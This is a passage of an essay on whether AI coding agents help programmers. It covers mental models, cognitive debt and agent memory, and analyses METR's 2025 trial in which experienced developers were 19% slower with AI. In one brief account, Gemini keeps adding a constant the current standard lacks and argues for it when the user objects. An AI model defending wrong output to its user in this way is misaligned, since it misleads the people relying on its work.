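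| **Writing it oneself** | **40** | **150** |

Delegating takes the expert four minutes longer, or 10%, because she has to explain how the bank behaves when she could have gone straight to the right file. The newcomer saves 70 minutes, or 47%. Without the agent, he would have spent most of his 150 minutes finding out how payments work. He spends less time than the expert on the specification because he doesn't know what to warn the agent about, but he then has to spend more time on checking and repair.

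The expert's result could easily reverse. If a better agent reduced the chance of repair from 40% to 10%, her total would fall to 35 minutes and delegating would be faster than coding by hand. Delegating would also be slightly faster if she did something equally useful during the five-minute wait and took less than a minute to get back into the task. But accuracy alone cannot make every task worth delegating. Specifying, waiting and checking take her 32 minutes even if the agent makes no mistakes, so a subtle change that needed as much explanation but only ten minutes of typing would still be quicker by hand.

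The estimate of the newcomer's saving may be too high, because he can only repair faults that he notices. Suppose delegation makes it 10 percentage points more likely that the shop will charge some customers twice, and that a colleague would need ten hours to trace and fix the problem. That adds an expected 60 minutes of work, which reduces the company's saving from 70 minutes to 10. This extra work counts against delegation only to the extent that the newcomer would have avoided the fault by writing the code himself. That is far from certain, since he might have deleted the same important check.

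Whiles's worry about learning can also be put in numbers. Suppose the newcomer does ten similar tasks by hand, and his time falls steadily from 150 minutes on the first to 40 on the last. The total is 950 minutes. If he delegated them all at 80 minutes each and learned nothing, they would take 800. Working by hand would leave him behind throughout those ten tasks, but knowing the code would then save him 40 minutes per task, and he would be ahead by the fourteenth. Studies that last a day or a month could miss this. The result would be different if he learned a good deal from checking the agent's work, or moved to another project after the tenth task.

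Several predictions follow from the inequality:

- AI should help least, or do harm, when people work on code they know well, especially if important decisions about it are unwritten.
- Familiarity with the particular codebase should matter more than years of programming. A veteran who has just joined a project should gain more than a junior developer who built it.
- Gains should be larger where the code, tests and documents already contain most of what the agent needs, or where a new program has no history to know about.
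- Experts should benefit as agents become more accurate, and the remaining time should go increasingly on specifying and checking.
- Planning before the agent writes code should save time only if it reduces waiting, checking and repair by more than the time spent planning.
- People who delegate without learning the code should do well at first and then fail to speed up in the way their colleagues do.

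METR's slowdown fits the first prediction, but it doesn't test the explanation, because Whiles developed the explanation after seeing the result. The larger gains among recent hires at Microsoft fit the second prediction, though that difference could easily be due to chance. An alternative explanation is that an expert might lose time simply because the assistants of early 2025 were bad at large codebases, however well she knew hers. We could distinguish the two explanations if agents became much more accurate without learning more about the project's unwritten history. Errors would persist on tasks that depend on that history if the theory-based explanation is right, but would fall on all tasks if the alternative is right.

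### Planning in rounds

The inequality makes planning look like a single step before the work starts. Conrad Irwin, writing in 2025 for Zed, a company that makes a code editor, described it as a loop. He had interviewed many software engineers, and thought that the effective ones repeatedly:

1. form a mental model of what the program should do;
2. write code that they hope will do it;
3. form a second model, of how the finished code really behaves;
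4. compare the two models, and change either the code or the requirements where they disagree.

In the online shop, the programmer might begin with the requirement that customers can try a second card if the payment fails. She writes the code and tries it with a simulated bank that takes the money but never replies. The code treats the missing reply as a failed payment and prompts the customer to pay again. She now sees that both the code and the requirement were wrong, because the requirement didn't distinguish a refused payment from one whose outcome is unknown. The team has to decide what the customer should see while the shop finds out whether the payment went through, and she builds that in the next round.

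A test based on the original requirement would have passed. To find the problem, she had to compare what the code did with what the shop needed, and be willing to revise her understanding of either. This is a reason to plan, and to keep planning after the first code is written.

Drawing on Irwin's loop, Jim Nielsen argues in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It’ll Fix Everything* that people who use language models tend to solve a problem by supplying more and more information, while a person thinking alone often simplifies their mental model until the problem becomes easy or disappears. He concedes that the comparison may be unfair. Still, delegating early may mean missing a simplification. An agent asked to handle two kinds of payment record will usually be judged on whether it handles both, when it might have been better to keep only one.

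### Irwin's claims about language models

Irwin thought language models could do the individual steps reasonably well but could not keep clear mental models across them. In his account, they assumed their code worked, guessed whether to fix the code or the test when a test failed, and sometimes deleted everything and started over. He thought this happened because models were bad at noticing missing information, gave too much weight to whatever they had read most recently, and made up details. He concluded that on non-trivial tasks they could not keep track of enough to reach a working solution through repeated attempts. He described these as current problems and hoped they could be overcome.

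That was in 2025. In September, Cerone (2025) was already suggesting in *Link of the Day* that toolmakers could build Irwin's loop into their products, citing Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, which takes a developer through a program one feature at a time. By 2026, programmers had also found ways around the problem of long contexts. Cooper says in *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming* that storing notes in files and regularly starting fresh agents has helped prevent the drop in quality that used to come as a conversation grew.

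Irwin's broad conclusion is no longer true. In August 2026, Simon Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Paul Dix on software for which AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months. It now runs reliably on millions of developers' machines. Later that year, Willison reported that most changes to his own projects arrived as pull requests that agents had opened for him. Such software is non-trivial, and the agents got it working through repeated attempts.

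But the million-line program was a translation from one programming language to another. The agents could run the old version and compare the results, so they seldom had to work out what the program was supposed to do. Dix thinks dwelling on this undersells the achievement, and he is right as far as Irwin's claims about scale and persistence go. The example is weaker evidence about whether agents can reconcile code with requirements that may be wrong. Nobody could have translated the shop's second-card feature from an older version, because the team had not yet decided how it should behave.

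Fowler (2026) observes in *Agentic Programming* that developers increasingly ask a model for code and review it instead of typing it themselves, but they remain responsible for what the software does and how it works.

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that language models cannot have a theory in Ryle's sense, because they learn from the texts that theory-builders produce and never do the building. Better agents could not so easily overturn this claim, since he regards a model's apparent understanding as an illusion even when it explains a program correctly. The case for delegation doesn't depend on whether he is right. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often the agent's changes are wrong and how long they take to check, and an agent could do well on both without having such a theory.

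### Does the model come before the code?

Many programmers would object that they can't form a good mental model before coding, because coding is how they form it. Tim Bray gives an example in *Build One to Throw Away*, a 2008 post on his blog, ongoing. He had written a small server for publishing web content, with fewer than 6,000 lines of his own code. He was an experienced programmer and knew the publishing standard it used as well as anyone. To make access control easy, he kept the files for editing and the files for reading in separate directory trees.

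A few months later Bray added a feature for managing whole publications, which touched most of the system. The two trees now made the code badly tangled. He switched to a single tree with two sets of web addresses pointing to it, which let him delete hundreds of lines. He doubted that anyone could have said, without writing the code, which design would work better, except people building their fourth system of the same kind, who already know what matters.

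Bray was defending a maxim that Brooks published in 1975: "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." Brooks meant that building the first version of a new kind of system teaches you how to build it. Twenty years later, he called the advice too simplistic because it assumed the waterfall model, in which a team finishes the design, then writes all the code, then tests the whole system. A team working this way can't discover that users hate the product until it has paid to build it. If it throws the product away and repeats the process, it risks paying for another one that users hate.

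Brooks now recommended growing a system in small steps. The team first builds a skeleton that runs but does nothing, with an empty placeholder for each function. Then it adds crude input and output and fills in the functions one at a time. Users can try the system early, and the team always has a working version. *History of Iterative and Incremental Development* traces the idea back to the short cycles of planning, doing, studying and acting that the quality expert Walter Shewhart proposed in the 1930s. Brooks still believed in thinking beforehand, and wrote that a team might well go through two or more rounds of design before writing any code.

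Parnas and Clements reached a similar position while defending a process that looks like pure planning. In their ideal version, programmers write down the requirements, divide the system into parts, specify how the parts connect and design the inside of each one before writing the program, which is the sixth of seven steps. But Parnas and Clements thought no system had ever been built this way and probably none ever would be. Customers don't know exactly what they want, people cannot keep all the details in mind, and important facts emerge only during the work, sometimes forcing the designers to revise earlier decisions.

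Parnas and Clements recommended following the ideal process as closely as possible anyway, because looking for facts before coding leads to better designs and less backtracking. Where a fact is missing, designers should note the gap and design as if that part will change. When they discover a mistake, they should correct the documents as well as the code. Parnas and Clements called this faking the process, because the finished documents describe a rational design that nobody arrived at rationally. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a clean proof instead of the muddled one they found first.

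Ryle had made a related point in a passage that Dave quotes. A farmer can stroll along a finished path, but making it meant digging and hauling gravel where there was no path. Ryle thought philosophers often confused explaining a theory one already has with building it. A tidy specification can mislead in the same way, because readers may assume its authors knew all of it before they started.

Naur wrote that building a program is the same as building its theory, and that there can be no right sequence of steps for doing so. Programmers must choose their own techniques to suit the problem. People who cite him for the rule that one should understand first and code second therefore go beyond what he claimed, though he would agree that code without understanding is a poor result.

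"Planning" can refer to two different recommendations. "Model first" means understanding the design completely before writing any code. Bray's experience and the reasons Parnas and Clements give count heavily against it, except for small or familiar problems. "Model in rounds" means starting with a provisional model, building enough to test it, and revising it before building more. Irwin's loop and Brooks's later advice both fit this description, and it is compatible with Naur's view.

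Even a provisional model should tell the programmer, before she asks an agent for the second-card feature, what a customer will see, which existing behaviour must stay the same, and what result would show that she had misunderstood the problem. Otherwise she can't tell whether the first version is good. But she doesn't need to choose every file and function in advance, and some of those choices would probably be wrong.

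Agents can make these rounds faster. Bray might have asked one agent for a version with two directory trees and another for a version with one, then added the new feature to both and compared them. Throwing away a version is much less painful when it took minutes to produce. But Bray found the flaw by struggling with the tangled code himself. If an agent had done that work and returned a feature that passed its tests, he might have approved it and kept both trees.

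## The case that a partial mental model is enough

Some programmers agree with Naur that understanding is the main product of programming, yet hand most of their coding to agents. The engineer Sean Goedecke defends this practice in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*. He concedes that even a careful programmer who uses AI ends up with a less detailed mental model than one who writes everything by hand. She may know what each part of a service does and how data flows between the parts, but not the inner workings of a component whose code she reviewed but didn't write.

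He argues that every mental model leaves something out. Before AI, programmers who knew every line of their own code still relied on libraries, an operating system and machine instructions that they rarely thought about. If leaving out any detail were a disaster, nobody could have written software. On this view, AI changes only how much a programmer leaves out.

A programmer can ignore the insides of Linux because its maintainers understand them, but the comparison is weaker for a component written by an agent. If the only reviewer skims the code, perhaps nobody understands how it works.

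Goedecke could reply that companies often end up with code nobody understands, and they cope. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, he says Naur was "dead wrong" to recommend discarding a program once its original team has gone. He argues that nobody could rebuild a large system from scratch because it contains thousands of quirks. Goedecke has taken over abandoned codebases by starting with one path through the program and branching out with careful changes. He allows that Naur may have had smaller programs in mind. The GCC compiler grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to over 14 million by 2015.

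He also points out that companies let people change teams, add libraries and install security updates, all of which make it harder to maintain a theory of the code. Companies accept this because they get something in return. AI assistants might offer a similar trade-off, since they make a detailed theory harder to build but a partial one faster to get. His experience is good evidence that people can rebuild a lost theory, but he gives no figures for how long it takes.

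### Rejecting most of what agents propose

Goedecke typically starts two or three agents at once and compares their work with his own model of the system. He rejects about 80% of it almost immediately. He reviews the other 20% carefully, and about half of that ends up in a pull request. He takes this as a sign that his own model still determines what he accepts, because otherwise he would accept most of what the agents produced.

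The rejection rate shows that he applies a standard of his own, but not that the standard is accurate. A programmer with a mistaken model would also reject plenty of code, and she might approve a fault that matched her mistake. If she has forgotten that the online shop's bank sometimes takes money without replying, a change that removes the check for an earlier payment will look fine to her.

By the time he wrote *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer in 2026*, Goedecke was starting every code change with an agent and giving agents every bug. They diagnosed about 80% of the bugs without help. One difficult bug took about fourteen sessions. Between sessions, he gathered logs, reproduced the fault himself and told the agents which explanations could not be right. An agent finally found the cause after his work had made the problem much easier.

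This is a good example of someone using a partial mental model. But in early 2025 Goedecke still wasn't using AI to write whole pull requests in areas he knew well, so we can't tell from his experience whether someone who had used agents from the start would have learned enough to steer them.

### Do agents still forget?

Goedecke thinks agents build theories too, at least local ones. Their logs show them forming a hypothesis about how a system works, testing it and revising it. He thinks the big problem is that they can't retain a theory, so they have to build it from scratch every time.

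That is now only partly true. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that five agents designed for interactive work keep knowledge between sessions, while another five, which treat each task as independent, keep none. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context but loads notes that it wrote earlier. The notes include decisions it could not work out from the code, such as why the shop checks for an earlier payment, but leave out the architecture, which the agent has to work out again. The notes also stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent doesn't have them.

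Such notes work very well when one fact is missing. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test program with two interchangeable login systems, only one of which the team had approved, and the code did not record which. Agents without memory repeated an earlier mistake in every run, but none did when given a note of the decision. This held for both a strong and a weaker model, though with only five runs each. In *Stratum*, Sehgal and Panahandeh (2026) tested agents on eight real bugs. Agents that inherited an earlier session's memory identified the faulty file in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for agents that could only search the code.

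The gains are smaller on a broader set of tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, gave Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, memories of earlier work on the same project. On 133 tasks that it usually failed, its success rate rose from 35.3% to 42.6% with the best memory system. The researchers also traced 115 failures to misleading memories, on tasks that the agent could solve without them. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage. Naur would have expected such mistakes from an agent that relied on written notes. When the agent received the full record of its earlier work, including the failed attempts, it needed about a third fewer steps than without memory, so short notes seem to leave out something useful.

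Notes also go out of date. Each of Copilot's notes cites particular lines of code, which the agent checks before relying on the note. GitHub deletes a note after 28 days unless an agent renews it by using it (GitHub, 2026), so a note about code that nobody touches for a month would disappear. Even so, GitHub found in a test on real users that developers merged 90% of the agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not.

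Agents can now keep facts, but they are much less reliable at judging when those facts apply. A programmer who delegates the details still has to make many of those judgements.

### From technical debt to cognitive debt

Critics call the risk of a partial model cognitive debt. The term comes from technical debt, which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt," he wrote, as quoted in *Managing Technical Debt*. A team can release imperfect code to save time, then repay the debt by rewriting it. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019) describes a feature that would take four days in clear code but takes six in confusing code, and he calls the two extra days interest on the debt.

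Cunningham later explained that his team had to update its code to match what it had learned, whereas with cognitive debt, people have to update their understanding to match the code.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces the newer term, "cognitive debt", to a study of essay writing, where it described people's weaker mental engagement when they used ChatGPT. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey brought the term into wider use among programmers in February 2026. She had taught a course in which student teams built products quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

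In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of a team. She says that no single person needs to understand a whole system, as long as the team shares enough understanding to change it safely. She distinguishes cognitive debt from intent debt, which is a lack of written goals and reasons. If the shop's programmers have forgotten why the payment check exists, they have cognitive debt. They also have intent debt if nobody wrote the reason down, in which case they may never recover it.

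*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt relative to what a person's or team's current or future work requires them to understand, so not knowing how a component works is a debt only if someone's work depends on knowing it, now or later. Goedecke could accept this definition. He and the critics disagree about how much understanding future work will require.

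### Haldar's reply that debt is leverage

Vivek Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, thinks the word "debt" makes the trade sound worse than it is. He was answering Geoffrey Litt's July 2026 talk, which Willison (2026) summarised as arguing that programmers must understand an agent's code well enough to keep taking part in the creative work.

Haldar, who has worked as an engineer and a manager at startups, replies that people often take on debt deliberately. A mortgage lets a family buy a house decades before they could pay cash, and financiers call debt leverage because it magnifies gains as well as losses. A startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product should try ideas quickly, even if its code will be harder to maintain. Storey partly agrees, writing that her students were right to focus on rapid feedback, though this built up cognitive debt.

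Haldar also argues that abstraction, the main way programmers manage complexity, allows them to forget the details underneath. For example, almost nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces. He wants programmers to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision they are making.

He admits that most agent-written code still needs supervision, and that people are bad at supervising. He cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who found in a 1983 paper on industrial automation that automating the routine parts of a job leaves a person with the rare, difficult parts and too little practice to do them well. This is a large concession, because a programmer who has put off understanding the code may have to learn how it works in the middle of a failure, when she has the least time.

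### When the saving runs out

Suppose AI saves a programmer 60 minutes on a gift-card page for an online shop, but because she doesn't learn the code, each later change to the page takes 10 minutes longer. After six changes, the saving is gone. Suppose also that studying the code for 30 minutes today would prevent those delays. The table compares using AI, with and without the 30 minutes of study, to writing the page by hand. All the numbers are invented.

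| Later changes | Never studies the code | Studies it today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes saved | 30 minutes saved |
| 3 | 30 minutes saved | 30 minutes saved |
| 6 | Nothing saved | 30 minutes saved |
| 20 | 140 minutes lost | 30 minutes saved |

She should study the code if the shop will keep changing the page for years, but if the shop will delete the page after a one-week sale, studying the code wastes half an hour. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) makes the same point about technical debt, which is a problem only if someone plans to change the affected part.

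Often nobody knows how long code will last. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the shop will keep the page and change it 30 times. If nobody ever studies the code, and each change therefore takes 10 extra minutes, the expected extra work is 0.3 × 30 × 10 = 90 minutes, more than the 60 minutes the AI saved. The programmer could instead wait and spend 30 minutes studying the code only if the shop decides to keep it. Her expected study time is then 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes, which leaves 51 of the 60 minutes saved, compared with 30 if she studies it today.

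This supports Haldar, as long as someone notices when a temporary page becomes permanent. Studying the code later may also take longer than studying it now. Waiting is still the better choice in this example unless the later study takes more than 100 minutes, but Storey warns that the reasons behind a decision sometimes can't be recovered. The programmer could guard against that loss by writing those reasons down today, even if she leaves studying the rest of the code for later.

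### Debt that nobody notices

Unlike a family with a mortgage, a team with cognitive debt may not know how large its debt is, because the code works, the tests pass and new features keep arriving.

Suppose the shop's team delegates every change and never studies the results. Each delegation saves 60 minutes but adds 10 minutes to every later change. The first change saves 60 minutes, the second 50, and the seventh nothing, so during the first six the team would have good reason to think the arrangement was working. From the eighth onwards, each change takes longer than it would have by hand, and by the thirteenth the team has lost all the time it gained.

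Tavantzis and colleagues found similar worries in a review of 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One source described a ten-minute fix that becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. The review also raises the possibility of a vicious circle, in which people who have lost track of their code rely more on AI because they can no longer judge its work. But practitioners who write about AI may be unusually keen on it or sceptical of it, and the researchers do not estimate how common the problem is. Storey's story about her students has no comparison group, and student projects could also fail before AI assistants existed.

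### Could agents repay the debt?

The most optimistic reply is that better agents will deal with the debt before it matters. Agents already reduce some technical debt. The software company Hyrax (2026) reports that a GitHub agent proposed 142 pull requests to move misplaced functions into more suitable files, and 112 were merged. But this doesn't reduce cognitive debt, because a programmer who remembered where those functions used to be now has an outdated mental model.

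Agents could reduce cognitive debt by explaining the code, so that people learn it faster. Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt revisited*, reports that some programmers already use AI for this, though elsewhere she warns that generated explanations can make a team appear to understand code when it doesn't. Agents could also take over later changes, so that people need to understand less. If an agent can change the gift-card page safely, the programmer no longer loses 10 minutes each time because they don't know how the page works. Willison adds that reading every line was never the most effective way to check software, so a person might verify a change without knowing the code in detail.

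If AI agents took over the later changes, that would undermine much of the case against partial models. But even a very capable agent could not recover the story of the unreliable bank if nobody had recorded it.

### What each side would have to show

Those who argue that a partial mental model is enough would have to show that teams who leave the details to agents can still change and repair their software months later, and that the time they save exceeds any extra work. They would also have to show that programmers can tell in advance which details are safe to ignore. Evidence that programmers reject many of the agents' changes is not enough, because the serious mistakes are among the changes they accept.

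Critics would have to show that missing understanding makes later work slower or less safe, even when the code is good and programmers have current agents to help them. A low score on a test of understanding would not be enough, since programmers might never need the missing knowledge. Critics would also have to show that the later delays exceed the time AI saved at the start.

One trial could test both claims. Researchers would randomly assign programmers to build a component by hand or with an agent, then ask the same people to change it six months later, with agents available to everyone. Some of the changes would depend on a reason the code doesn't record. Borg and colleagues ran a similar trial, but they gave the second round of work to newcomers and did not let them use AI.

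## Does AI slow programmers on code they know well?

METR's early 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that AI coding assistants can slow programmers down. Its 16 developers should have had good mental models of their code, since they had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. This finding is about the tools of that time, as the developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4.

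### How the trial worked

The projects were large and public, and had strict standards for new code. On average they were ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, divided where possible into tasks of two hours or less, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were already listed, nobody could look more productive by splitting them up. Becker and colleagues analysed 246 completed tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

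On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, after a short training call. On the other tasks, they could search the web but could not use any AI, including AI autocomplete. They recorded their screens and logged the time they actively worked, including time spent on revisions after another developer had reviewed the pull request.

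Becker and colleagues paid developers by the hour, which could have encouraged slow work. They considered a bonus for each finished task, but feared that developers would split up tasks or cut corners to earn it. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if developers dawdled more in one condition than in the other.

### Why the figure is 19% and not 34%

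Becker and colleagues set out to estimate

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

If tasks took 90 minutes with AI and 60 without, S would be 0.5, meaning they took 50% longer with AI. A negative value would mean AI saved time.

The raw averages from the trial give a slowdown of 34%. But random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had estimated beforehand that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. Chance easily produces a difference of that size (p = 0.28), but it still inflates the measured slowdown. Dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by 116/106 reduces the slowdown to about 22%.

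The published figure comes from a regression that makes a similar correction task by task:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(estimated time without AI) + ε

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, δ describes how actual times rise with the estimates, and ε is the part of the time that the equation doesn't predict. Because the equation uses logarithms, allowing AI multiplies the time by a constant factor, e^β. This factor is estimated to be 1.19, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it. Logarithms also reduce the influence of a few very long tasks, which may explain the rest of the gap between 34% and 19%.

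The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, as METR later reported. That is decent evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Becker and colleagues also tried other ways of doing the calculation:

| Calculation | Extra time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main regression | 19% |
| Raw averages | 34% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | 20% |
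| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings in place of developers' own time logs | 25% |

The last row covers only some of the tasks. For those tasks, the figure from the developers' own logs is 24%, so the developers don't seem to have misreported their hours in a way that made AI look bad.

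### Are 16 developers enough?

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) argued that this experiment could not support a precise estimate. A coin flip determined which tasks allowed AI, but the developers chose the order of the tasks. If they did the tasks without AI while fresh and left the others until they were tired, working with AI would look slower than it was. Recht also objected that the regression assumes AI changes everyone's times by the same proportion.

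Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as narush (2025), that the concern about order was valid. METR had no evidence that the order had affected the result but could not rule it out.

The assumption that AI had the same effect on every developer matters less. The coin flips didn't depend on who was working on a task, so the regression still estimates an average effect if AI helped some people and hindered others. The effect probably did vary, since three quarters of the developers slowed down and a quarter sped up according to the individual estimates. But those estimates are far too noisy to identify who gained. For Ruben Bloom, a participant who works on the LessWrong forum's code, the interval for AI's effect on his tasks ran from 200% more time to 40% less.

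Recht would have preferred a plain comparison of average times. That comparison gives the 34% figure, so rejecting the regression leaves a larger but less reliable estimate of the slowdown. He also asked METR to publish its data, which it has since done.

The study had only 16 developers, which is a bigger problem for generalising its result. The interval reflects the variation among 246 tasks, and 16 other developers on other projects might have had quite different results. Becker and colleagues do not claim that their participants represent most programmers. They write that their findings are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

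### Developers believed they were faster

METR described the study's design to two groups of experts, asked them to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers. The developers made their own forecasts before each coin flip and gave a final estimate after the study.

| Source | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
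| Developers, forecast before each task | 24% less |
| Developers, estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. At least one economist did, and expected tasks to take 82% longer.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't. They misjudged how much AI would help overall, but they had some idea of where it would help most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

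Weeks of practice barely changed the developers' belief that AI made them faster, perhaps because nobody did the same task twice. A developer who spent two hours on a bug with AI couldn't tell that it might have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. Or they may have judged speed by effort. One said working with AI felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they may have valued something about it besides speed.

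The gap is a reason to be careful with later surveys. In one published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup when asked how much AI increased the value of their work, which METR suspects is because they had such gaps in mind. The respondents may well have been faster, since the tools had improved a great deal by then, but the trial shows that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

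### Where the time went

The screen recordings give some idea of how developers lost time. Becker and colleagues had people label what developers were doing in 143 hours of video, about ten seconds at a time. They dropped recordings with technical faults, forbidden use of AI or large mismatches with the time logs, which left 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. One developer said he spent the waits on Twitter. The rest of the difference was time spent writing prompts and idle time, when nothing was happening on the screen.

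Suppose again that a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. By these shares, programmers spend about 11 of the 119 minutes reviewing and cleaning up, and 5 waiting. Those 16 minutes don't account for all 19 extra minutes, and any coding time that AI saved would leave more time to explain. So prompting, idling or something else must also have taken a fair amount of time. These figures are rough because the people labelling the videos started with the shorter ones.

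Most of the extra time came before review. Revisions after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but the difference was not significant. Becker and colleagues found the pull requests similar in quality.

### One participant's account

Domenic Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser and that many people use for automated testing. He has maintained it since 2012. Over several weekends in March and April 2025, he worked on nine tasks with AI and ten without, for about 31 hours in total.

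Two of the AI tasks took up more than a quarter of that time. He expected to spend 30 minutes finding out why some tests were slow, but spent over four hours. He expected to spend an hour writing a large batch of new tests, but spent 4 hours and 20 minutes. At first he wondered whether he had been unlucky, since both tasks might have taken longer by hand. But he had overestimated some tasks and underestimated others, both with AI and without it, so he decided to trust the average rather than second-guess single cases.

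He was most surprised by how badly Cursor's agent matched the style of the existing code. The neighbouring folders were full of examples, yet the new tests left out the customary link to the bug report. Some of them tested an invented problem instead of the one a user had reported. After he refined his instructions, the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong in some bizarre way, so he had to start a new session.

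The agent also did poorly at turning web standards into code, although these are public documents written almost like programs. Denicola thought the models were relying on older versions from their training data. In one case Gemini kept adding a constant that the current standard doesn't contain, and responded with long justifications when he objected.

He found repetitive work more fun with AI because he could make a game of getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible. But when he looked back through his notes, he did not think the work had gone faster. On the tasks without AI, he had simply written code for a project he knew well.

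Quentin Anthony, another participant, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that programmers call language models tools but treat them more like a magic bullet. He compared them to a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything, and said it is more enjoyable to keep pressing the button than to do the hard work of finding the bug. To avoid this, he writes a function himself if the model hasn't produced a working one in about ten minutes.

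### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed to it, six were unlikely to have contributed, and the other nine were unclear. They warn that they had too little data to test each one properly, so these judgements are tentative.

The first likely cause is the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to ignore it whenever it didn't help, and they didn't use it at all in about 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. A developer who correctly judged when AI would help would be no slower with permission to use it than without. Optimism explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down, but the slowdown itself needs another explanation.

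AI slowed the developers partly because its output was unreliable. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they often had to read and test a suggestion before they could reject it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

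The projects' size seems to have made this worse. One participant described a large restructuring in which the AI introduced as many errors as it fixed. Another saw the agent start editing unrelated parts of a very long file. The earlier trials that found large time savings used much smaller or newer programs.

The other two causes bear directly on mental models. One is the developers' familiarity with the work. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they had often done before, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Their comments fit this pattern. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone commits code) for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. But someone who maintained a very specialised part of a project saw no way for an agent to do better there.

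The last cause is tacit knowledge. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong places. Another knew that a line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software. The model didn't have this information, and he found such things very hard to put into a prompt. The online shop's check for an earlier payment is an example of the same problem.

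### Was it inexperience with the tools?

The most common objection to the trial is that the participants did not know how to use the tools. More than half had never used Cursor before. Willison thinks that AI assistants take much longer to learn than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who had just started learning. The one participant with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor worked faster with AI.

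Becker and colleagues found little other sign of a learning effect. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI did not meaningfully change the result, and the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use. Nearly all the participants had used chat assistants before the trial, most for tens or hundreds of hours.

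Rush added that earlier trials had found gains among people with similar or less experience with their tools, so a learning curve would not explain why this trial came out differently. That argument is fairly weak, because steering an agent through a million lines of code may take much more skill than accepting a suggested line. His better point is that people who have used AI for a thousand hours may have become worse at working without it, in which case the gain measured in a trial would partly reflect their lost skill. He agreed that the trial can't show what happens after hundreds of hours.

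Denicola had little experience with agents, because his employer, Google, did not allow staff to use most outside coding tools at work. He doubted that his inexperience explained much, since he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. He thought the better way to save time would be to write detailed instructions for all nine AI tasks and run nine agents at once, reviewing each one's work while the others continued. The trial did not test this approach.

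Several other explanations are possible. Some participants said the trial led them to use AI more than was sensible, though comparing them with those who used it normally showed no clear effect. Developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

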